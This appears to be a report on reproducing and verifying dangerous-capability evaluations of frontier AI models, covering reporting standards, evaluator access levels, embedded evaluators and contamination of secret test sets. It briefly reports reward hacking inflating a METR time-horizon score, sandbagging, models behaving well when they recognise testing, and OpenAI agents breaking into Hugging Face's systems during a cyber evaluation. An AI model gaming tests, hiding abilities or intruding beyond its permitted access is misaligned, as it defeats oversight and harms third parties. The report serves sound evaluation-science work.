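Anthropic's report, for example, covered a private set of 33 questions on knowledge of biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed that the questions concerned specific steps in making a weapon, but not whether they required recalling facts or planning. One sample question would have resolved much of that uncertainty. The number of questions is also useful because it lets readers estimate how precise a score is. A score of 50% on 33 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 17 percentage points.

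The developers already had some of the missing information about how they drew conclusions from results. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI set indicative thresholds internally. Reed and colleagues want them to explain how results would combine to move a model into a higher risk category. They accept that a company may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, and ask only for an indicative, revisable set of results that would justify the higher category.

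A few sentences would have filled other gaps. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not how the scores related to human expertise. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This comparison with experts is a little unfair to them, because they faced a harder answer format than the model did on the virology test.

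These findings describe three reports from more than a year ago. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and they acknowledge that reasonable readers could score the same reports differently. The study is better evidence of what developers tended to leave out in 2025 than of what their reports contain now.

### The Virology Capabilities Test in two formats

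SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols, also shows how one line about method can change what a score seems to mean. OpenAI's report on o3 used a single-answer multiple-choice format. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, so the new model seemed no better at troubleshooting than the old one.

After OpenAI published its report, SecureBio published its recommended format, in which a model has to identify every correct option. This is considerably harder. A model guessing among five options has a 20% chance of picking a single correct answer, but only a 1 in 31 chance, or about 3%, of picking the exact combination when any combination could be correct. When SecureBio tested the models in this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

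Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached saturation, the point at which a test stops separating strong models. This is possible, but a score of 59% leaves a lot of room for improvement, so something other than the maximum score would have to be limiting both models. The evaluations also differed in more than format. OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio's prompts may have differed from OpenAI's. Measuring the effect of format would require running both formats on the same questions with the same prompts.

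Both pairs of scores could be correct. Re-running OpenAI's version might well produce the tie again, and re-running SecureBio's might produce the same gap. Both reproductions would then succeed, but they would still support different answers to whether o3 gave more help with virology than o1.

OpenAI did disclose the format, and it could not have flagged a departure from SecureBio's recommendation, which had not yet been published. But it could have warned readers that choosing a single answer was the easier task and might hide a difference between the models. In the same report, OpenAI clearly explained that it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic.

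### Stating the claim and the checks

A year later, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gave outside evaluators similar advice. It recommends that a report state what claim the evaluation was set up to test and what evidence there is that the result is valid. It distinguishes claims about what a model can do, claims about how well its safeguards hold, and comparisons between models.

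The choice of harness depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. To estimate the most a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and choose a harness, or a fixed set of them, in advance. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary in question. A reader who doesn't know which of these an evaluator intended can easily mistake a fair comparison for an estimate of a model's limit.

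For agentic tests, OpenAI wants six things in the report:

- the claim
- enough about the tasks to show what skills they test
- the tested system, including its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, in attempts, tokens, time and money
- the elicitation methods, and how closely the test reflects the broader claim
- the validity checks, and how any confirmed problems affected the score

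An evaluation report has to state the budget because the score may still be rising when the budget runs out. In a UK AI Security Institute test on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget tried. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound. A developer that leaves out the budget can present the score as the model's limit and use it to claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

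OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success where evaluators can measure repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, this is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. A model that succeeds 5% of the time at $50 an attempt costs $1,000 per success on average. Many attackers could easily afford that, even though a 5% success rate looks low in a table of results.

The validity checks cover contamination, reward hacking, sandbagging and other hazards that STREAM's criteria mostly omit. OpenAI's example of good practice is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which a time horizon of roughly 13 hours fell to about 6 once METR stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking. The report gave both estimates and the reason for the difference.

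STREAM is stronger on interpretation than OpenAI's playbook, whose six items do not include a human baseline, a confidence interval or the results that would have changed the conclusion. A report that followed the playbook fully could describe a test very well and still leave readers unable to judge what score should worry them. The two lists work better together, and most of what each adds would take only a few sentences to report.

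OpenAI asks the evaluators who test its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable because a stripped-down interface can make a model look weaker than it is for actual users. But it also gives OpenAI some influence over the conditions of an independent test, which is one more reason for evaluators to report which harness they used and why.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends, in more detail than either list, that evaluators who refine their prompts or marking scheme as they go record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Without this record, a reader can't tell whether a harness worked on the first try or was the best of twenty attempts.

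### Records that software can read

Comparing reports by hand is slow, and Reed and colleagues compared only three. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the same kind of information into machine-readable records. Its system combines benchmark descriptions, details of evaluation runs and information about models, mostly from existing databases. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, but it deals with benchmarks in general rather than dangerous-capability tests in particular.

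Each score gets a path through up to five levels: the family of related benchmarks, any composite that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, the part the model attempted, and the scoring rule. A report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" could refer to several sets of problems. The path identifies the score as accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by one evaluator. Such a record for the virology test would have put the single-answer and multiple-answer scores on different paths, which would have kept readers from confusing them.

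The records can also show automatically what is missing. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score, such as the temperature, the token limit or the prompt template. For results that both a developer and an outside party had reported, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the fields and the developers none.

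Some of the missing settings may exist in documents that the databases had not captured, so these figures measure what a reader can find in the records, not everything published. The gaps in the records still make a test harder to repeat, because a team cannot use a setting in an obscure appendix unless it knows where to look.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so there was nothing to compare them with. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences of that size might come from chance, different settings or mistakes, and a reader cannot tell which without knowing the settings.

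Such records suit facts that fit in a field, such as a temperature or a token limit. An argument that a virology quiz score bears on the danger from a novice doesn't fit as easily. Reuel and colleagues also deliberately left out decisions that evaluators rarely publish, such as commitments made before a test, which they leave to separate preregistration systems. For dangerous-capability evaluations, the records will therefore probably help more with repeating a test than with judging its conclusion.

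### Details that could help an attacker

Evaluators have good reasons to leave some things out of a public report. A test question about a weapon may contain part of the instructions for making it. Details of how testers got past a model's safeguards may let others do the same. Published questions may end up in the training data of later models, and elicitation methods may be worth money to a competitor.

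McCaslin and colleagues propose a two-part remedy, in which the developer first redacts as little as possible. One of their examples is a question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name, the relevant trait and most of the answer blacked out. A reader can still see how many parts the answer needs, how much technical detail it contains, and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test.

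When a developer has to leave details out of its report, it uses attestation. It gives the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, then says so in the report and includes the third party's statement about them. Under STREAM, a developer loses no marks for omissions handled this way.

This seems a sensible compromise, but its value depends on what the third party did. Readers learn little about the prompts from a statement that an institute received them. If the institute's experts read the prompts and found that they followed good practice, that is evidence about the quality of the elicitation. But it would take a re-run to show that anyone else would get the same score, and the experts could approve of every prompt in a test that had little to do with the threat model. The third party should therefore state in its attestation what it examined, what it ran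 itself, and which claim it is vouching for.

The exemption is also broad, since STREAM lets developers leave out proprietary methods as well as dangerous ones. Elicitation methods are often both, and they are among the details that a second team needs most. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx, as reasons not to take a company's own safety evidence on trust. Those cases are a reason to check omissions made for commercial reasons with particular care, since the public gains much less from them than from keeping dangerous methods secret.

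### What the rules require

These proposals are not binding, and neither is NIST AI 800-2, the American draft guidance on automated benchmarks. One of its three main parts covers analysing and reporting results. Comments on the first public draft closed on 31 March 2026, and the international network's July guidance still referred readers to that draft.

CAISI, the centre that wrote it, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the centre's next piece of guidance, a draft on measuring uplift through experiments with people rather than benchmarks. The centre asked for comments on the draft in November.

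The EU's Code of Practice requires more of the companies that sign it, but most of the detail goes to the regulator. Signatories give the AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The report has to describe their evaluations and results and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples are better evidence than the single question that STREAM requires, because the developer can't pick flattering examples. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

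California puts more emphasis on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, places the most duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years.

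A summary could meet California's requirements without giving the prompts, the token budget or the number of runs. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act requiring large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. The governor signed the act in December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

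## Reproducing tests on models that outsiders cannot hold

Even a complete record of a test is of limited use to someone who can't run the model. Most frontier developers keep their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour) private, so outsiders send prompts to the company's servers and get answers back. They can re-analyse scores or re-grade transcripts that the company shares, but they can't re-run a test, re-implement it or try new questions unless the company lets them query the right model.

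### Why the public model is often the wrong one

A company may measure dangerous capabilities on a helpful-only model, one that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This is sensible because an attacker may find a way past the safeguards. Outsiders usually have only the public version, which refuses many of the questions. If the company reports 70% and an outsider gets 25%, both scores may be right because they come from different systems. Charnock and colleagues add that query limits may keep users of the public interface from making enough runs for a statistically significant result.

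The company may also have tested an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Outside evaluators with access before release have the same problem, since the company may keep changing the model while they work. The problem goes back at least to GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a forum post, quotes a statement about the Alignment Research Center, the group from which METR grew. According to the statement, the group still had to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (further training) before anyone could reliably judge the risks of the model OpenAI launched.

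A model can change after release while its name stays the same. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests retesting after significant updates, such as access to web search, a longer context window or the option for users to fine-tune the model. Eventually the company retires the model, and outsiders can no longer test it. METR encountered this problem when it re-measured its time horizons.

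Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a model after a newer one replaces it, because independent replication depends on that access. A company could keep the exact version behind each published score available to a few evaluators for a year or two. It would have to pay for storage and servers, but that cost seems small next to the value of settling disputes about scores.

### What each level of access lets an outsider check

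Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as test a model themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that no law yet makes outside evaluation compulsory.

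The Code requires signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It does not specify what any of these standards involves. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level for each standard. The last column of the table relates their levels to the checks in this report.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time | Checks it permits |
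|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query the model before release, including checkpoints and helpful-only versions; read its reasoning; switch filters on or off | Outline of training topics, system prompt, the model's tools, statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days | Run one's own version of a test; tell a refusal from an inability |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also fine-tune on one's own data, change how the model samples its answers, see the probability of each token | Also sampling settings and a detailed description of the company's tests | At least 20 business days | Match the original settings; measure success rates with less noise; see whether fine-tuning brings out more ability |
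| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and alter the model's internal states, and fine-tune it towards any objective | Also the contents of the training data, the design of the harness, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Re-grade the company's transcripts; look for contamination; look inside the model for signs of sandbagging |

Access to token probabilities can save many queries. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs 100 attempts to estimate this rate with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. With token probabilities, a single query gives the rate. This works only if the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it produced, so the evaluator still has to average over many attempts.

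The access levels group together things that a company could offer separately. A strict re-run requires the sampling settings, which come with AL2, and for an agentic test it also requires the harness, which comes only with AL3. It doesn't require access to the model's internal states. A company worried about theft could therefore offer AL1 access to the model along with the sampling settings and harness, which would let an outsider repeat the test exactly. Charnock and colleagues accept such mixtures, and they think companies could safely offer AL2 now.

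White-box access matters more for checking a rule-out claim, because a model that scores low may still have the ability being tested. Charnock and colleagues report that researchers have used such access to uncover harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in models with public weights. In January they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a closed model.

### Testing whether an interface still serves the same model

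Someone who reaches a model through an interface can't see which model is answering. An evaluator can prepare for this during the original evaluation by sending the model a fixed set of prompts, many times each, and keeping the answers as a reference sample. Later, the evaluator sends the same prompts to the interface with the same settings and uses a statistical test to check whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model.

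In the simplest case, each answer is a yes or a no. Suppose the model answered yes to a borderline question in 100 of 200 reference runs, and now answers yes in 120 of 200. If nothing has changed, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is

standard error = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of runs in each sample and p is the overall share of yes answers, here 0.55. That gives about 5 percentage points. The observed gap of 10 points is 2.0 standard errors, barely enough to reject the hypothesis of an unchanged model at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 runs in each sample, a gap of about 4.4 points would be enough.

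Longer answers need a measure of how similar two texts are. Write S(old, new) for the average similarity between an answer from the reference sample and one from the new sample, and S(old, old) and S(new, new) for the averages within each sample. The evaluator then calculates

D = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 S(old, new)

If one model produced both samples, an old answer resembles a new answer as much as it resembles another old one, and D is close to zero. To find out how large D could get by chance, the evaluator shuffles the labels "old" and "new" among the answers to each prompt, recalculates D, and repeats this about a thousand times. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the evaluator concludes that something has changed.

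The conclusion depends on where the reference sample came from. If somebody collected it from the public interface a month after the company's evaluation, a match shows only that the service has not noticeably changed since then. Anyone can produce a trustworthy reference sample for a public-weight model by running the weights, but for a private model the sample has to come from the company or an evaluator with access to the tested version. A company that wanted to hide a change could supply answers from the new model. A company could avoid this suspicion by having an independent evaluator collect the sample on the day of the test and keep it.

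The evaluator also has to keep the prompts private, or the company could recognise them and send them to the old model. Frequent checks produce false alarms. Someone who tests weekly at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the company changes nothing.

Neither result provides much evidence about dangerous capabilities. A new system prompt could change the answers without affecting what the model can do, and answers to everyday prompts could still match after the company had tightened its biology filters. The test also can't show how the public model relates to a helpful-only version that outsiders never queried. It is most useful when a second team gets a different score and wants to know whether the likely cause is its own code or a change in the model.

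### Time, money and permission to publish

Outside evaluators with early access rarely get the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. The evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

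With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and basic prompts, but they usually can't build a new harness or repeat a test that went wrong. This makes them more likely to miss a capability than to report one that isn't there. A hurried outside test that finds nothing therefore adds little support to a company's claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability.

The public knows about SecureBio's lost day because SecureBio follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which evaluators disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Evaluators have no agreed rules on what they may publish. Some post their full reports, while in other cases the public sees only a short passage in the AI company's model report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power.

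An evaluator can depend on a company without taking a fee. METR says that AI companies give it access to their models and free computing, but no other payment. It has disclosed that this support gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with AI company staff. The field has a few dozen organisations, so people with the right skills and no such ties are rare.

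### Evaluators inside the companies

During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting independent evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do serious damage while the company is still using it internally. The danger at that stage also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by querying the model. A model may also behave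 well because it recognises that it is being tested. In May, Apollo Research (2026) gave this evaluation awareness as a reason for white-box access.

This is a strong argument about models that might act against their own developers, but it applies less to misuse by the public. Whether an amateur could use a model to make a pathogen depends mostly on the version that the company releases, so evaluators should test the final checkpoint. The main problem with testing for misuse is that evaluators get only four days with that checkpoint.

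The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* on 18 September 2026, with more than 100 signatories. It asks for evaluators who have no other significant business with the company and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. It also asks companies to embed several organisations, give them the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, and let them publish after a time-limited redaction process. Finally, it calls for evaluators to be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues if they reach unflattering conclusions.

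Anthropic's first embedded partner was Accenture, a consulting firm that also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, which seems to breach the first condition. In October, Anthropic let in six people from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have office space, company computers and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish, but those in the middle tier do not.

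OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. Apollo is sending six people for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* summarises the limits on their access, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms on publication. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
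|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Broad access, except to customer data, privileged legal material and details of model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| **Talking to staff** | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can propose others |
| **Redactions** | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may say publicly whether they were justified | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |
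| **What staff say** | Under the general rules on redaction | Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent proof before publishing it |

METR's terms at Anthropic come much closer to the Forum's conditions, although OpenAI has brought in more organisations at once. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics of OpenAI's programme said that the scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, accused the company of quietly walking back Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz calls the four organisations good choices but concludes that the agreements fall short of the promise.

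As OpenAI describes them, the four assessments focus on alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and safeguards, and none re-runs a dangerous-capability test. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal states of models during training, which goes further than anything Charnock and colleagues had found in January, but the analysis is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Readers who want independent confirmation of a biology score still have to rely on short tests like the one SecureBio ran.

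### Why companies hold back

Companies have real reasons to limit access. A helpful-only model could assist a crime if a criminal obtained it. Evaluators who can see token probabilities may be able to infer parts of a model's architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds architecture details from METR by default because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details when they matter enough. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

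Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have to keep their test questions secret from the developer, or the questions lose their value. An evaluator who runs private questions through the developer's interface has to trust the developer not to save them.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risks. An interface can expose some of a model's internal workings while the weights stay on the company's servers, and accounts can expire automatically. Auditors in other industries already work under confidentiality agreements and in supervised reading rooms. These measures address the worry about theft fairly well, but they help less with release schedules, since no technical tool will give testers twenty days when the schedule allows four.

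Of the reasons for withholding evidence, commercial secrecy is the hardest for outsiders to assess. In November METR published a report, begun before the embedding programme, on the speed of Anthropic's AI development. METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was studying. That may be true, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence would have been dangerous to publish.

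### Whether companies act on outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. Stephen Casper and his co-authors classified 211 of these as adverse results that might pose a credible safety hazard, and judged that 179 of the 211 involved significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response from the company.

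A response counted only if it was a concrete step, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that fixed a flaw without publicly crediting the finding would be counted as not responding. The 86% is therefore better evidence of what the public can verify than of how often companies ignored a warning. Casper also signed the Forum's letter, so he has a public position on the subject.

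Even so, only 25 significant findings led to a response that an outsider could trace. The study found that governments took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy to some extent, and took binding action on only one. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. METR can only publish its findings, while bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour.

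### Access and evidence

The warning in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies to all these arrangements. Suppose an evaluator joins the developer of the invented laboratory quiz and repeats its test on the same helpful-only model. A score close to the company's 85 would show that the company tested the version it named and did not pick a lucky run, but not whether the questions came from a manual in the training data or whether the quiz is closely related to practical laboratory work.

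Access can still help with validation. The same evaluator could search the training data for the manual, write fresh questions and try them on the same checkpoint, or compare the quiz score with records of what people achieved with the model. An outsider could not do any of this properly. Apollo plans something similar at OpenAI. One claim it will assess is that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use, and it can check this using records of real work as well as tests.

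The value of an outside review therefore depends largely on who chooses the question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and addressed a validation question, among others, by assessing whether the evidence was adequate for the company's claims. But Anthropic had chosen those claims, and much of the evidence came from internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public can't see. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, which gives it more room to ask whether the company has been looking for the right failures.

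Evidence that convinces an embedded evaluator may never reach readers. Apollo Research argues that an independent party can review sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which makes the company's claim more credible without revealing any secrets. This is still attestation, so everyone else has to trust the reviewer. The Forum's request for several embedded organisations would help. If two teams examine the same records separately and publish where they disagree, readers who can't see the records at least learn which conclusions depend on one team's judgement.

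## Test questions that are kept secret

A second team needs the questions as well as the model to reproduce an evaluation. Evaluators often keep dangerous-capability questions secret to prevent contamination and to avoid publishing parts of the instructions for a weapon.

Who should not see the questions depends on which of these reasons applies. Hazardous questions must be kept from the public, but the developer can usually see them, and its own specialists may have written them. To prevent contamination, evaluators mainly have to hide questions from the developer, because the developer trains the models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), suggests that evaluators share hazardous questions only with vetted recipients who need them, and tell everyone else how they built and checked the set, perhaps with invented examples. To prevent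 contamination, it suggests that they hold back part of the set, ideally in the care of an impartial body.

Leaked instructions for growing a pathogen also do more harm than a test question that leaks into training data, because an evaluator can replace the question, but nobody can take back the instructions once they are published.

### How much memorised questions add to a score

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the questions and gets all of those right. On the rest it gets a share p right, which is its true score. Then

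observed score = c + (1 − c)p

If a model has memorised a share c = 20% of the questions and its true score p is 40%, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%. The leak adds c(1 − p), or 12 points. The same leak adds only 4 points for a model with a true score of 80%, because that model would have got most of the leaked questions right anyway. The two models score 52% and 84%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32. A developer that compares a new model with an old one on a leaked test may therefore underestimate the improvement.

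Evaluators can also run the formula backwards. If they write new questions of the same kind, the score on those estimates p, and

c = (observed score − p) / (1 − p)

In the invented laboratory quiz, the model scored 85% on the original questions and 52% on fresh ones, which gives c = 0.33/0.48, or about 69 memorised questions out of 100. This estimate assumes that the fresh questions are as hard as the old ones and that the leaked questions were no easier than the rest. It also treats memorisation as all or nothing, although a model that has read the manual may do better on a question without being able to recite the answer.

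Leaks are common in general benchmarks. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that score inflation from leaks grows with the amount of leaked material and the size of the model. Even an unpublished test can leak by accident when an evaluator runs it through the developer's interface, despite contracts and promises not to keep logs.

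### What secrecy hides from outsiders

Outsiders who lack the questions can't re-run the test, even with the right version of the model. They also can't judge how relevant the questions are to the threat model or find mistakes in the answer key.

Mistakes in the answer key usually lower scores, because the grader rejects correct answers. If the key is wrong for 20% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 80%. These mistakes are a bigger problem than contamination for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a low score is more convincing if the questions have leaked.

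Audits of two general benchmarks found many such mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them private, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the set thoroughly. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected on 12 June and another 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that models' scores rose but their ranking stayed broadly the same.

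SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, a model has to change the code so that it passes a set of software tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after three engineers had vetted each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) presented an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In about a third of the 138, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. For one task, the tests imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so many correct solutions crashed. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

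The 59.4% and the 42% aren't comparable, because OpenAI audited tasks that its model often failed, and faulty tests are probably more common among those. The 82 flawed tasks it found make up 16% of the full set, and the 362 tasks it didn't audit may include more flawed ones.

OpenAI also found contamination. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests needed a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning included information from its training about which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the description's wording for some tasks. Bad tests had therefore lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified while leaks raised them, and readers could not separate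 the two effects using the overall score alone.

Anyone with enough engineers could have done OpenAI's audit, and readers can look up the tasks it names. FrontierMath's problems are mostly secret, so hardly anyone outside Epoch could have audited them. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew their own, but other outsiders had only the 12 public problems and still can't check most of the corrections.

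Publishing the test questions doesn't seem to have led to earlier audits, though. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it, and Epoch corrected FrontierMath 19 months after announcing it. Someone has to pay the reviewers whether or not the questions are public. OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then audited it too after pass rates on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

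### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A secret test can still give one developer an advantage. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI needed the company's permission to disclose this. Epoch got permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3, but didn't at first explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but 50. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. Many of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known about these arrangements, and Epoch accepted that it should have told them.

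In the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one commenter called the funding an obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems, and another commenter argued that breaking a written, binding commitment would carry more legal risk. Nothing in the thread or in Epoch's statement shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had no good way to find out.

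The 50 problems with withheld solutions were supposed to let Epoch check for memorisation by comparing a model's score on them with its score on the other 250. But with only 50 problems, this comparison could miss a large effect. If a model had memorised 20% of the 250 and its true score was 40%, its expected scores would be 52% on the 250 and 40% on the 50. The standard error of that 12-point difference is 7.6 points, so the gap would be only 1.6 standard errors, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. OpenAI also had the statements of the 50 problems, and a company with the statements could hire mathematicians to solve them.

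On its *FrontierMath* page for a later set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI offers different terms: anyone can pay to use the programs that check solutions, and no organisation will get exclusive access. Nobody has solved these problems, so there are no answers to leak. Dangerous-capability tests can seldom use this approach, because evaluators need to know what a correct answer looks like.

### Eight remedies

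The table lists the main ways to get some of the benefits of openness without publishing the whole test.

| Remedy | What goes in | What comes out | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample question | A real question and answer, with dangerous details blacked out | An example for readers to judge | The test contains at least one question like this |
| Marker string | A unique run of characters in every copy of the test | A way to filter the files out of training data, or to probe a model for them | A model that can complete the string has probably seen a copy; failure proves little |
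| Second private set | New questions of the same kind | A second score | How far memorisation inflated the first score, if both sets are equally hard |
| Deposit with a government institute | The questions, answer key and code | The institute's opinion, or its own score | Whatever the institute checked |
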